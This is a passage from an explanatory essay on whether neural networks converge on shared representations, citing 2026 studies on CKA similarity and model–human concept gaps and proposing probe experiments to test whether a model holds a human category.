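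Researchers also disagree about what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was greatest on problems where the models' reasoning failed. The paper attributes this remaining similarity to shared design and data.

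Even complete agreement between networks would not show that they represent what the designers care about. Two encoders that receive images without depth will both represent a hovering gripper much like a real grasp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues on philosophical grounds that similarity between representations does not settle what they represent, and it recommends studying how networks use them in tasks. The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which one model must contain another's concept, but similarity scores do not test those conditions.

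Networks can also agree with one another and differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared which kinds of experience, such as sensory or social, models and people associate with abstract concepts. The models' answers correlated much more strongly with one another's than with people's.

Answers alone cannot show whether these models lack the human concept or have it but don't use it. Bob's models also give wrong answers, yet a probe still recovers the right ones. An experimenter could study the category judgments the same way, by training probes on people's answers about some objects and testing them on others where the model and people disagree. If the probes matched people's answers, the model would contain the human category and its own answers would come from a different readout. If even flexible probes failed, the model would probably lack the distinction, and the failure would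 be much stronger evidence of mismatched concepts than a wrong answer about an olive.
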